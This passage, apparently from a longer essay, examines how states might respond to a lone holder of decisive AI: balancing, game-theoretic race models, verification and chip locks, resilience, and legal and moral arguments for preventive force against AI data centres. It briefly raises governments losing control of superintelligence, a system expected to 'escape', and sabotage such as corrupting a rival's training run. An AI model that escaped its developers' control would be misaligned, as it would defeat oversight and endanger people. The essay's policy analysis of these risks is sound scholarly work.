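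The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States far stronger than any other country. *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) reported that the United States was about to spend more on defence than the next 15 to 20 biggest spenders combined, while using only 3.5 per cent of its national income. Its economy was twice the size of Japan's, the next largest. Yet most other major powers had been cutting their military spending as a share of their economies since 1995. Russia and China announced a "strategic partnership", but neither made a commitment to it that required much sacrifice. Russia mainly sold China weapons that Soviet engineers had developed.

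Brooks and Wohlforth give several reasons why other powers did not form a coalition against the United States. Oceans separate it from the other great powers, so it seemed less likely to seize their territory than Napoleon's France had been. If China or Japan had armed itself heavily enough to challenge the Americans, it would have frightened its neighbours first. Several governments would have had to coordinate their forces against a single one, and some of them were American allies who benefited from the existing arrangement. The United States was also already dominant, and Brooks and Wohlforth find precedents for coalitions that stopped a state from becoming dominant, but none for weaker states uniting to topple one that already was. A coalition against a lone holder would therefore have a much better chance if it formed before the technology worked.

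Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a world with one superpower was both durable and peaceful. *Unrest Assured* points out that his definition of stability combines durability and peace, though either can exist without the other. No great power fought the United States in the decade or so after the Soviet collapse, but American forces attacked Serbia, the Taliban's Afghanistan and Iraq. A dominant state that faces no rival coalition may still be dangerous to weak countries.

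Other scholars thought opposition had begun in a quieter form. In *Soft Balancing against the United States*, Pape (2005) described *soft balancing*, in which states use international institutions, economic measures and diplomacy to delay and frustrate a dominant state without challenging its military superiority. The best-known example is French, German and Russian opposition to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Pape warned that if the United States continued its aggressive military policies, soft balancing could prepare the way for hard balancing through rival alliances and arms programmes.

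In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) replied that an action counts as balancing only if the state would not have taken it against a weaker United States. They examined the four cases that Pape's side cited most, including Iraq and Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme. They found no evidence that American power itself had motivated the other governments, and thought that economic interests, regional security, domestic politics and ordinary disagreement better explained their actions. Allies had also defied Washington in the 1960s, when France left NATO's military command and the main European allies refused to help in Vietnam, but nobody supposed then that they were trying to balance the United States.

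Whatever its motives, the opposition did not prevent the invasion of Iraq. Votes at the United Nations might embarrass the sole holder of a decisive technology or give others some time, but they would not stop a holder that was determined to act.

American dominance may also have ended since then. A reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, published by the Cato Institute, argues that the United States now faces growing counterbalancing pressure despite a defence budget approaching a trillion dollars, and that its technological lead might not decide a war with China. If so, other powers did eventually push back, but they had decades to do it, and a lone holder of AI might not give them that long.

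The comparison is weakest on the question of survival. Russia and China kept their nuclear weapons after 1991, and American weapons protected Germany and Japan. Paul (2005) observes in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* that none of the second-tier powers feared losing its sovereign existence as American power grew. Weaker adversaries had more to fear and behaved differently. Paul lists Iran, North Korea and Saddam Hussein's Iraq as regional challengers, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

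A holder that could disarm its rivals would give China a similar reason for fear. By Walt's criteria, it would be extremely powerful and well equipped to attack. Distance would offer little protection, because cyberattacks can be launched from anywhere. Only the holder's apparent intentions could reassure other states. But such power would make resistance less likely to succeed, so states might oppose the holder desperately before the technology worked and submit once it did.

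### Two ways to model the race

Governments could try to avoid a monopoly by agreeing that nobody will build the technology. Such an agreement could fail because each side would cheat if it could, or merely because each suspected the other of cheating. The two problems need different remedies, as a small example shows. The figures are one country's payoffs, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
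|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 2 |

If the United States is sure that China will refrain, it does better to refrain too, and get 4 instead of 3. If it is sure that China will build, it does better to build too, and get 2 instead of 0. When it is unsure, let p be the chance that China refrains. Refraining is then worth 4p, while building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so refraining is better only if p is above two-thirds. An American government that wanted an agreement, but thought China only 60 per cent likely to keep it, would still build, because building would be worth 2.6 and refraining 2.4.

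Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a *trust dilemma*. Both sides want to cooperate, and each holds back only because it is not confident enough that the other will. Inspections can solve the problem by raising that confidence.

Now suppose that building alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Building yields 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p however likely China is to refrain. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side builds whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Proof that China would refrain would not persuade the United States to do the same, because building alone would earn it 5 and mutual restraint only 4. An agreement would have to penalize cheating by more than 1 or make sole possession less attractive in some other way.

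Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma because even the winner might lose control of its system, or the few people directing it might overthrow the government. They also explain why a government that understood this might race anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. If an agreement could reduce the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10 per cent, the United States should therefore refrain, even though it could not be certain that China would comply.

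A country may need little confidence in the other's restraint to justify its own. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative figures, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side and a joint race is worth 1. If refraining alone is worth 0 and building alone is worth 2, which fits their description, a country should refrain whenever it thinks the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to refrain too.

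These figures assume that the people in charge share the authors' fears. A president who expected to direct the superintelligence might not count the concentration of power as a loss, and an official who trusted the engineers would worry less about losing control of it. Either might value building alone more than joint restraint.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, allow for either game. In their model, two countries each choose a steady pace of development or a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence first. It receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Both pay a cost c if either accelerates, because haste makes accidents, misuse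 and war more likely. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is a country's expected gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting the cost. If this gain is smaller than c, the steady pace is stable as long as each country expects the other to keep to it, as in a trust dilemma.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that keeps to the steady pace while its rival accelerates has a 20 per cent chance of coming first. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent, a gain worth 0.3 × 80, or 24. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate. If it is 30, both would rather go steadily, but in this model each must be at least 80 per cent confident that the other will do the same, which is the gain divided by the cost (24/30).

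So the dispute is more about how dangerous haste is, how much the winner gains and what leaders believe about both than about game theory. Evidence of a race does not settle the dispute, because governments that distrust each other will race in either game. Adding more choices can make matters worse. In Root's single-round model, the two countries can also sabotage each other, and they end up doing so even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

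Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. Each country can then keep to a steady pace and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Suppose that in every year without a breakthrough, each country earns 3 if both go steadily and 2 if both race, while one that accelerates alone earns 4. With a shared cost of 10 and the other figures as before, the threat works if the chance of a breakthrough each year is 10 per cent, but not if it is 50 per cent, because the race is then likely to end too soon for the loss of future cooperation to matter enough. The threat also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated. Governments that want an agreement therefore have reason to make it and set up inspections while the technology still looks distant.

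### Sharing the technology or limiting it

Katzke and Futerman mention proposals for a single international superintelligence project. If the United States and China built it together, neither would have a national monopoly. But the project would be a sole holder, and the country that hosted its data centres might seize them. Giving each member a copy of the system would prevent that, but any member could use its copy against outsiders. Requiring every member's consent for each important use would protect the members from each other, but would let one government block a use that the rest urgently needed. Brazil would gain much security only if it belonged to the project and had a vote that could affect its decisions.

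Limits on development would avoid these problems but need verification. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets. The Baruch Plan had the same drawback. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and both civilians and the armed forces depend on it.

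Katzke and Futerman accept that these difficulties probably rule out a treaty on AI in general. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because they expect building it to require unusually large data centres, which satellites could see. A country could keep its military AI at other sites, away from inspectors. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could catch what satellites missed.

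Katzke and Futerman's optimism depends on a superintelligence project being easy to tell apart from ordinary business. If a company reached superintelligence by gradually improving the models it sold to banks and programmers, inspectors would have to examine much of the commercial AI industry. Katzke and Futerman also concede that verification would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far fewer chips.

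Controls built into chips could preserve a balance between countries without a ban. For example, the United States and China could agree to fit their chips with locks that prevent more than a fixed number from working together unless both governments supply a code. Neither could then begin a much larger training run without the other's consent. But the locks would have to withstand owners with plenty of time and money to break them, and somebody would have to find the older chips that had no locks. Even perfect locks would equalise only computing power, so a country with much better algorithms could still pull ahead.

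### Making second place safer

Other proposals would let the race continue but make losing it less frightening. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to threats of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and could cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could about foreign AI, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind.

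Resilience is the most important part of Mazarr's plan. It includes stronger cybersecurity, protection for power grids and other infrastructure, and preparation to run essential services when some of their systems fail. The country would harden, hide and disperse its AI facilities. It would also keep many different means of retaliation, so that no attacker could expect to use superintelligence against it with impunity.

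Some of these measures work against each other. The United States would try to learn everything it could about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. If China did the same, each country would know less about the other and might fear it more. Mazarr's plan also relies on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. A country can repair a weakness that a slightly better foreign system exposes, but it may not have time if the leader suddenly pulls far ahead.

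Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy they call "AGI Rideout", which aims to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter adversaries' new AI-enabled weapons. This would also leave American leaders with more choices later. A separate RAND paper suggests that resilience could become a competitive advantage if damaging AI incidents grow more common.

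Resilience might weaken the race, even though Frelinger and Mueller do not intend it to. In the example based on the model by Abraham and colleagues, second place was worth 20, and a country could gain 24 by accelerating alone. If better defences and believable promises of restraint raised the value of second place to 70, that gain would fall to 9, below the shared cost of 10. A steady pace would then be possible, though each country would need to be 90 per cent confident that the other would keep to it. Frightening a rival about what the winner will do to it makes the race harder to stop. If second place meant subjugation, worth −100, the gain would be 60, and the countries would race even if the shared cost were 30.

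*Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* makes a similar recommendation because the outcome of the race is uncertain. A government cannot be confident of winning if it does not know what its rivals have built or stolen. Investigators discovered in 2023 that the Chinese hacking operation Volt Typhoon had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. The essay recommends starting with steps that require little sacrifice, such as joint work on safety standards and verification methods. Later, the competitors could use AI-driven industry to produce defensive weapons on a vast scale.

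The order of events is a serious problem for this plan. The essay places the mass deployment of verifiably defensive systems last, after AI has greatly expanded what factories can make. Until then, a country with the new factories could use them to build offensive weapons. It would have to agree to switch to defensive systems, and let others verify the switch, just when its advantage was greatest.

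Smaller countries could adopt some of the same defences. Brazil, for example, could keep the controls of its power grid off the internet, store spare transformers and practise counting votes by hand. These measures would make petty threats less effective and give Brazil more time to respond in a crisis. They would not protect it from a holder with a decisive strategic advantage, who could defeat the defences or use other means.

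### Who takes part in the negotiations

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, call for a global security architecture that keeps enough stability among competitors. The obvious place to begin negotiating it is the dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026. As of early October, that dialogue was too new to judge by results.

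Dialogue between the two governments could be useful even before it produces a treaty. Each could tell the other which projects would alarm it, and their experts could try out inspection methods at a single site. Frank discussion may be enough to start cooperation in a trust dilemma, where each government wants the other to know that it will refrain from building, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would make the same promises and then build anyway. Neither government can be sure which situation the other thinks it is in, so agreements that inspectors can check would be far more useful than friendly statements.

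Countries without the most advanced AI have mostly asked for a voice and a share of the benefits. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil and India as well as China, called for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI and for developing countries to have fair access to it. Both would help Brazil, but even with a seat at the United Nations and the best AI tutors in every school, it could still be unable to stop a lone holder from dictating its policies.

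An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily protect Brazil either. The two governments would care most about systems that could threaten their nuclear forces, and might leave each other free to build cyberweapons capable of coercing a country without nuclear weapons. Brazil would therefore have reason to ask that the limits cover attacks on third countries and that some inspectors come from neutral states. Although Brazil is militarily weak, it can bargain with its rare earth reserves, which are among the world's largest but have so far been little mined. It would lose much of that leverage if it waited until a holder's AI had found substitutes.

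## When preventive force could be justified

A government whose rival will soon have sole control of a decisive technology may be tempted to attack if bargaining has failed and nobody will join it in a coalition. It might even gain by attacking, but neither the temptation nor the possible gain gives it a right to do so. European lawyers argued for two centuries over the closely related question of whether a state may go to war merely because its neighbour is becoming too strong.

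### Growing power as a ground for war

Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who taught law at Oxford, thought preventive force could be justified. In *De Iure Belli* (1598), he argued that a ruler need not wait to be attacked if striking first is safer, and that nobody can dictate what others should fear. He wanted Europe to unite against Spain and the Ottoman Empire, which he accused of plotting universal dominion. He thought it better to keep anyone from becoming too powerful than to look for a remedy afterwards.

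Gentili did not need such a broad principle to justify his own example. Spain had sent an armada against England in 1588, so the English had better evidence of Spanish intentions than the size of the Spanish Empire. His principle would let any frightened government start a war against a state that had attacked nobody, because he offered no test for telling a reasonable fear from a foolish one.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius rejected the doctrine in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625). In the chapter *Defense of Person and Property*, he accepted that weakening a growing power might be expedient but denied that it was just. He wrote that life never offers complete security and that the remedy for uncertain fears is precaution, not violence. He allowed a man to strike first at an assailant who reaches for a weapon with apparent intent to kill, but not to kill someone who is only plotting to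 poison him, because someone who knows of a plot can avoid it or go to the law. Grotius requires "moral Certainty" that a neighbour has both the forces and the full intention to injure us, in a passage on Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*.

Grotius's argument is weaker for a sole holder than it was for ordinary neighbours. The poisoner's intended victim has time to go to a magistrate, but a country facing a sole holder has no court that can restrain the holder, and it may soon run out of time. Grotius's demand for evidence of intention, however, does not depend on there being a magistrate.

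Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist, took a middle position in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He argued that power is a threat only when combined with the will to do harm, but that a state that has shown injustice, greed or a desire to dominate gives its neighbours grounds for suspicion. When such a state is about to become much stronger, they may demand guarantees from it, and may use force if it hesitates to give them. In the same way, a traveller who sees a stranger aim a musket at him in a forest may defend himself without waiting for the shot to confirm the stranger's intent. Vattel thought the right to act grows with both the probability and the size of the danger, so a state whose survival is at stake may act on weaker evidence than one that risks a small loss.

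Vattel's main example shows how this reasoning can mislead. At the start of the eighteenth century, several powers fought to keep a grandson of Louis XIV of France off the Spanish throne because they feared that France and Spain together would dominate Europe. Vattel thought the fear reasonable given Louis's record. But the grandson kept the throne after a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and Vattel conceded that events had shown the policy to be too suspicious.

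Vattel also wrote that his rule would seldom put states at much of a disadvantage, because a state hardly ever gains remarkable power without giving others just cause for complaint. That was plausible when states grew mainly by conquest. But a country can build data centres on its own soil and write better software without wronging anyone, so a lone holder could become dominant before its neighbours had the evidence Vattel required.

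Immanuel Kant seems to agree with Gentili only about states that have no common authority above them. In *The Science of Right* (1797), he based such a state's right of prevention on a neighbour's preparations for war, or merely on a formidable increase in its power. But he regarded this condition as "devoid of right", as Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* explains, and thought states had a duty to leave it. Two years earlier, in *Perpetual Peace*, he had asked whether weaker states may join in attacking a power that has grown frighteningly large. He argued that a state that announced this policy would suffer the harm it feared sooner, because the stronger power would strike first, and he concluded that a policy that defeats itself once it becomes public is unjust. Supporters of MAIM hope that a public threat will instead make the stronger power hold back. They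 may be right if the stronger power cannot strike first without suffering unacceptable harm.

### The law on striking first

In December 1837, British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *America's Airstrikes on Iran* describes this *Caroline* test, which lawyers still use to judge whether a state may use force before it is attacked.

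The UN Charter of 1945 forbids the threat or use of force against other states, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest reading, a state must wait for the attack. Many lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but few go further. Karnavas asks in *The Israeli Strike on Iran* whether the law can reasonably require a state to wait for a nuclear explosion.

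The Charter does allow the Security Council to authorise force against a threat to the peace even if no attack is imminent. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council could never authorise an attack on either of them.

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981 tested these rules. The Israeli government believed that Saddam Hussein wanted the reactor for making bombs, and argued that a raid after it had started up would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. On this account, Israel's last good chance to act came well before any Iraqi attack was imminent. A government that fears a future lone holder is in the same position. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted a resolution that strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter and held that Iraq was entitled to redress.

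The raid destroyed the reactor but may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that the raid turned an unfocused nuclear effort into a determined secret programme. Hal Brands and David Palkki found in captured Iraqi records that Saddam wanted a bomb to support a future war against Israel. Israel may therefore have been right about what Saddam wanted and still have made the danger worse.

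### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel attacked nuclear, military and energy sites in Iran, and the United States then bombed nuclear sites there. According to *Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?*, Israel's ambassador told the Security Council that the Israeli attack was a "preventative strike". The Brussels Times' *European silence on US-Iran tensions exposes cracks in UN Charter defence* summarises both countries' formal justifications. Israel claimed that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which supported armed groups that attacked it, and that the strikes were a last resort to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The United States claimed to be defending Israel.

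Most international lawyers rejected prevention as a justification for attacking Iran. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whose analysis Middle East Eye reports, distinguished three views of self-defence: that a state may use force against threats that might arise later, only against imminent attacks, or only after an attack has occurred. He wrote that most lawyers find the first view untenable, and judged the Israeli attack "almost certainly illegal". Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) places the burden of proof on the attackers and argues that they could not meet it, because they were not responding to an armed attack by Iran. Governments were less united. The United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself, as Just Security notes.

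Israel had a stronger case that it was already in a conflict than that it could use force preventively. An essay from the Israel Democracy Institute discusses whether Israel's attack began a new war or a new stage of an old one, and concludes that there is no right to preventive self-defence. The Jewish Independent reports that Israel's supporters cite the International Court of Justice's judgment on Nicaragua, which they read as letting a state defend itself against a government heavily involved in armed groups' attacks. Critics reply that each use of force must still be necessary and proportionate. Even if Israel's supporters are right, China could not use the existing-conflict argument to justify attacking an American AI project, because the two countries are not fighting.

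On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States struck Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Officials called the operation pre-emptive, but the Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026) reported that they had presented no detailed public evidence of an imminent attack. Chris Gevers, a law professor quoted there, warned that if dangerous capabilities were enough to justify force, states would in effect decide for themselves when the Charter applied. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, found no legal basis in the American letter to the Security Council (*An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, 2026).

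Ostrovsky (2026), in *Legally blind*, defends the strikes as part of a war that Iran had waged for decades, directly and through armed groups, and argues that diplomacy had failed. The claim about diplomacy is hard to reconcile with Dawn's *Death of the ‘Rules-Based Order’*, which says that American and Iranian negotiators had agreed only days before the strikes to keep talking.

Dawn also reports that the 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme by months. Eight months later the attackers attacked again, this time with regime change among their stated aims. One strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. A government planning a single limited raid on a data centre may likewise have to choose between repeating the raid and widening its aims.

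### What modern philosophers would require

Some philosophers think the *Caroline* test is too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that a state may strike first against a "sufficient threat", even if no attack is imminent. The other side must clearly intend to do harm, its preparations must make that intention a real danger, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He thought Israel met this standard in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and talked of destroying Israel. Walzer doubted that Egypt had actually decided to attack, so on his view a first strike can be justified even if the other side would never have attacked. He thought the fear of Louis XIV's growing power did not meet the standard.

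Walzer's third condition is easy to meet with a lone holder, since waiting may mean losing any chance to resist. His second, active preparation for attack, is harder to apply. An army in the desert has few peaceful uses, but a system that could cripple a foreign power grid may also be used to design medicines, so work on it is not clear evidence of preparation for attack.

David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004), written after the American invasion of Iraq, argues that a general right to wage preventive war would cause far more war than it prevented. Power shifts constantly, and each large shift would permit the declining state to attack. The rising state would know this and could claim a right to attack first. Frightened leaders judge threats badly, and some leaders would use the right as a pretext for wars they wanted anyway. Luban allows a narrow exception for attacking a militaristic state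 that has a violent ideology and a record of violence and is building up the means to do great harm.

Few states fit this description, so the exception would not permit a war at every shift in power. But someone still has to decide which states fit. The American government thought Iraq did in 2003, and Iran's government would probably say the same of the United States. Luban's exception would also not cover a dangerous holder that had behaved well while others could still punish it.

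Jeff McMahan raises a different problem in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006). In his theory, people are *liable* to attack if they have done something that means a necessary and proportionate attack would not wrong them. His objection can be set out in four steps:

1. It is normally wrong to kill people who are not liable to attack.
2. People become liable by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm.
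3. Before an aggressor has begun to act, most of the people whom a preventive war would kill bear no such responsibility.
4. A preventive war therefore needs a much stronger justification than ordinary self-defence.

McMahan does not think this rules out every preventive war. Leaders who are already planning an unjust attack are responsible for the danger, and soldiers may share some responsibility because they have agreed to fight where their government sends them. Killing people who are not liable may also be permissible as the lesser evil, but only if it prevents a far greater harm.

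The objection is especially serious for an attack on a data centre. A director who knows the government wants the system for conquest may be liable, but an engineer who reasonably thinks it is for medical research is not, and neither are the electricians, the cleaners or the people next door. An attacker could avoid much of the difficulty by destroying equipment while the building is empty, or by launching a cyberattack that hurts nobody.

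Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane are more willing to permit preventive force, but they do not trust governments to judge their own cases. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they argue that because everyone's basic human rights matter, force may be justified to prevent massive violations that are not yet imminent. Since a government may be mistaken or dishonest about the danger, they would require it to present its evidence to the Security Council first. If the Council blocked the request, the government could turn to a coalition of democratic states. Afterwards, an impartial body would examine what happened, and a government that had attacked without good reason would face penalties, such as paying for the damage.

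The later review would be hard if the attack succeeded, since nobody could observe what the holder would have done with the technology. But reviewers could still check whether the project was what the attacker had claimed, as inspectors did when they looked for Iraq's weapons after 2003. The coalition is a bigger problem, because Beijing would not accept a group of American allies as an impartial judge of Chinese AI, and those allies might never approve an attack on an American project, however dangerous it was.

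### Applying the conditions to a lone holder

These writers disagree about a good deal, but their main concerns can be expressed as six conditions for preventive force. The danger must be grave enough and probable enough, there must be no gentler remedy left, the harm done must be proportionate, the attack must be likely to succeed, and someone with proper authority must approve it.

A decisive strategic advantage in the full sense would meet the condition of gravity, because its holder could permanently end other countries' independence, but an advantage that only let its holder dictate better terms of trade would not. The distinction matters because a government that fears losing its markets has a strong incentive to describe that loss as a threat to its survival.

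Anyone considering preventive force has to weigh probability, proportionality and the chance of success together. Suppose a raid on a data centre would kill 200 people and carry a 2 per cent risk of a war that killed 10 million. Its expected toll is 200,200 deaths, nearly all of them from the war. If the raid reduced the chance of subjugation by 5 percentage points, it would do more good than harm only if subjugation were worse than about 4 million deaths. If it reduced the chance by only half a point, the threshold would be about 40 million. McMahan's argument would require a still greater benefit, since most of the dead would not be liable to be killed.

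A raid that only delays the holder may achieve little. A year's delay is valuable if negotiators use it to agree on inspections, or if other countries use it to protect their own forces. But if the holder rebuilds in secret and its leaders become more hostile, as may have happened in Iraq after Osirak, the raid will have killed people and left the attacker in a worse position.

For force to be a last resort, a government must first try the remedies that have a reasonable prospect of working, including the ones it dislikes, though it need not try hopeless ones. China could not claim to have run out of alternatives if it had demanded inspections of American laboratories while refusing them in its own.

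No existing institution could properly authorise an attack on a permanent member of the Security Council. A reasonable compromise between banning all such attacks and waiving the requirement for authority is to make the attacker do what it still can. It should publish its evidence, win over states that have nothing to gain from the attack, and agree beforehand to an outside investigation. A ban would leave everyone defenceless against a permanent member bent on conquest, and a waiver would reward governments for leaving the institutions broken.

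### Acting while the evidence is weak

In an ordinary dispute, a government can wait until it knows more. Waiting is much more dangerous if the holder could soon make resistance impossible. But an attack is most likely to work early on, when the holder may not have built the system, its leaders may not have decided what to do with it, and those who eventually control it may not yet be in office.

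A calculation shows how far the closing opportunity can justify an early attack. Suppose abuse of the technology would do 100 units of harm and an attack would do 10, counting everyone it affects. An attack today has a 60 per cent chance of preventing the abuse. The government could instead wait a year and attack only if the holder proved dangerous. To favour waiting, suppose the government would know for certain by then whether the holder was dangerous.

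| Chance that an attack would still work in a year | When attacking now does less harm than waiting |
|---|---|
| 60% | Never |
| 20% | If the chance of abuse is above 20% |
| 0% | If the chance of abuse is above about 17% |

If the government could attack just as effectively later, it should always wait. If that opportunity is closing, attacking early can be the better choice, but only when abuse is fairly likely. For the earlier government that put the threat to its survival at one in eight, attacking now has an expected harm of 15. Waiting has an expected harm of 11.25 if an attack might still work in a year and 12.5 if it could not, so the government should wait even if it will never have another chance to attack.

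If abuse would do harm of 1,000 instead of 100 and there would be no second chance, attacking now would be better whenever the chance of abuse was above about 1.7 per cent. Under Vattel's rule, too, a large enough danger can make up for a small probability. Attacking on such odds would be like imprisoning everyone with a 2 per cent chance of committing a murder. Most of the prisoners would be innocent, and the seriousness of murder would do little to justify imprisoning them. The reasoning also has no obvious limit, because a frightened government can always imagine a worse harm and so justify attacking at a still lower probability.

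The calculation may therefore rule out an attack, but justifying one also requires evidence about this particular holder, beyond the general fact that power is dangerous.

### Threats, refused inspections and clean records

Suppose a holder demands Brazil's rare earth mines, threatens to destroy the country's power grid if it refuses, and has started to prepare the attack. This meets Walzer's conditions and even Grotius's demand for certainty. The threat already violates the UN Charter. Force against the systems the holder plans to use could be justified even if the deadline were weeks away, though it would fail Webster's test because Brazil would still have time to deliberate. The force would have to be used before the holder became too strong to stop, and probably by countries better armed than Brazil.

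A verbal threat alone does not justify preventive force. When President Trump talked of making Canada the fifty-first state, he was not preparing an invasion. Leaders often make angry speeches, and if each one counted as a declaration of war, few governments would be at peace.

A holder's refusal to admit inspectors is only weak evidence of abuse if a harmless holder would probably refuse too. Suppose a non-holder puts the chance of abuse at 12.5 per cent. It estimates that a dangerous holder would refuse inspection 90 per cent of the time, and that a harmless one would refuse 60 per cent of the time to protect its secrets. A refusal then raises the chance of abuse to only about 18 per cent. If inspectors could work without seeing those secrets, so that a harmless holder would refuse only 10 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise the chance to 56 per cent. Non-holders therefore have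 good reason to design an inspection that a harmless holder could accept, and to offer to undergo it themselves.

Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors for years, partly because he did not want Iran to know how weak he was, and by 2003 he had no weapons stockpiles to hide. A second essay in Just Security argues that Iran's incomplete cooperation with nuclear inspectors was a matter for the Security Council and gave no individual state a right to attack. The same should normally hold for AI. Refusing a fair inspection justifies suspicion and economic pressure, but it would support a case for force only if there were also signs of hostile plans.

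Gentili might permit an attack on a holder that had neither threatened anyone nor refused inspection, but Grotius, Vattel, Walzer and Luban would not. Those four are right when the only fear is that the holder will conquer others. Everyone else's complaint about the holder's unchecked power does not make the holder's engineers liable to be killed.

The case for force could be different if the holder might lose control of its own AI. Vattel's test requires bad intentions, which a careless government may not have. Grotius allowed people to defend themselves against a sleepwalker or a madman, because he based the right on the victim's need to survive, not on the attacker's guilt. Others could therefore have a right to stop a government that went ahead with a system its own scientists expected to escape, whatever the government hoped to achieve. Grotius would still require the danger to be immediate,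 and experts would have to agree far more than they do now about how such systems behave.

### If every frightened government had the same right

A right to attack a future sole holder would belong to every country that feared one. If China may bomb American data centres because the United States might soon dominate it, the United States may bomb China's for the same reason. The United States could also cite China's preparations to attack. Gentili accepted that a war can be just on both sides, since people can seldom be sure who is right. Grotius denied this, because one side's right to attack would imply the other's duty not to resist.

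A rule that allowed states to attack whenever they feared a rival's growth might permit many wars. If there were 20 pairs of rival states, and in each pair one side had a 10 per cent chance every year of coming to fear the other's growth, the rule would permit two new wars a year on average. Many of those fears would prove groundless, as Vattel thought the fear of a French prince on the Spanish throne had.

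One reply is that sole control of a decisive technology is much rarer than an ordinary shift in power, so a right to use force only to prevent sole control would not apply to most arms races. It would also not permit a holder to attack countries that were merely catching up, because they would be about to become its equals rather than gain sole control themselves. It would therefore not justify General Groves's 1946 proposal.

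The reply works less well before anyone has won the race, which is when an attack would be easiest. If the United States and China were both close to a decisive lead, each could sincerely claim to be preventing a monopoly, and the rule would permit both to attack at the most dangerous moment. Requiring evidence of hostile plans, and requiring other states to examine it, would reduce the number of cases where force is allowed. Neither requirement would help much if two hostile governments each had real evidence against the other. The better policy then is for both to accept the same limits. Whichever refuses fair terms has the weaker claim to be defending itself.

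### Coercion short of force

Governments need much less justification for coercion that stops short of force. Vattel thought that states could always lawfully form alliances against a formidable power. They could also give one another trade privileges that they denied to the feared state, because everyone is free to grant or withhold favours. On this view, China could stop selling rare earths to a holder that had done nothing wrong, unless it had promised to sell them. An embargo can still be unjust, since one that cut off medicines could kill more people than a raid on an empty building.

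Threats are harder to defend than embargoes, because the Charter prohibits threatening force as well as using it. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, so is the threat to use it. A Chinese threat to fire missiles at any American superintelligence project would therefore probably be illegal, even if it worked and China never fired a missile. One can reply that a threat that prevents a disaster may be morally better than staying silent and within the law, as many people say of nuclear deterrence. But that defense depends on the threat working, and the government that makes it has to be prepared for it to fail.

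Lawyers tend to judge a cyberattack by its effects. One that wrecked cooling equipment and started a fire would probably count as force, but one that only corrupted a training run might be unlawful interference without being a use of force. Since corrupting a training run would kill nobody directly, McMahan's objection would hardly apply, and a government could reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need for a missile strike. It would still have to find out what else the data centre was running, since a hospital's records might be on the same machines.

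## When the holder is a company or a small group

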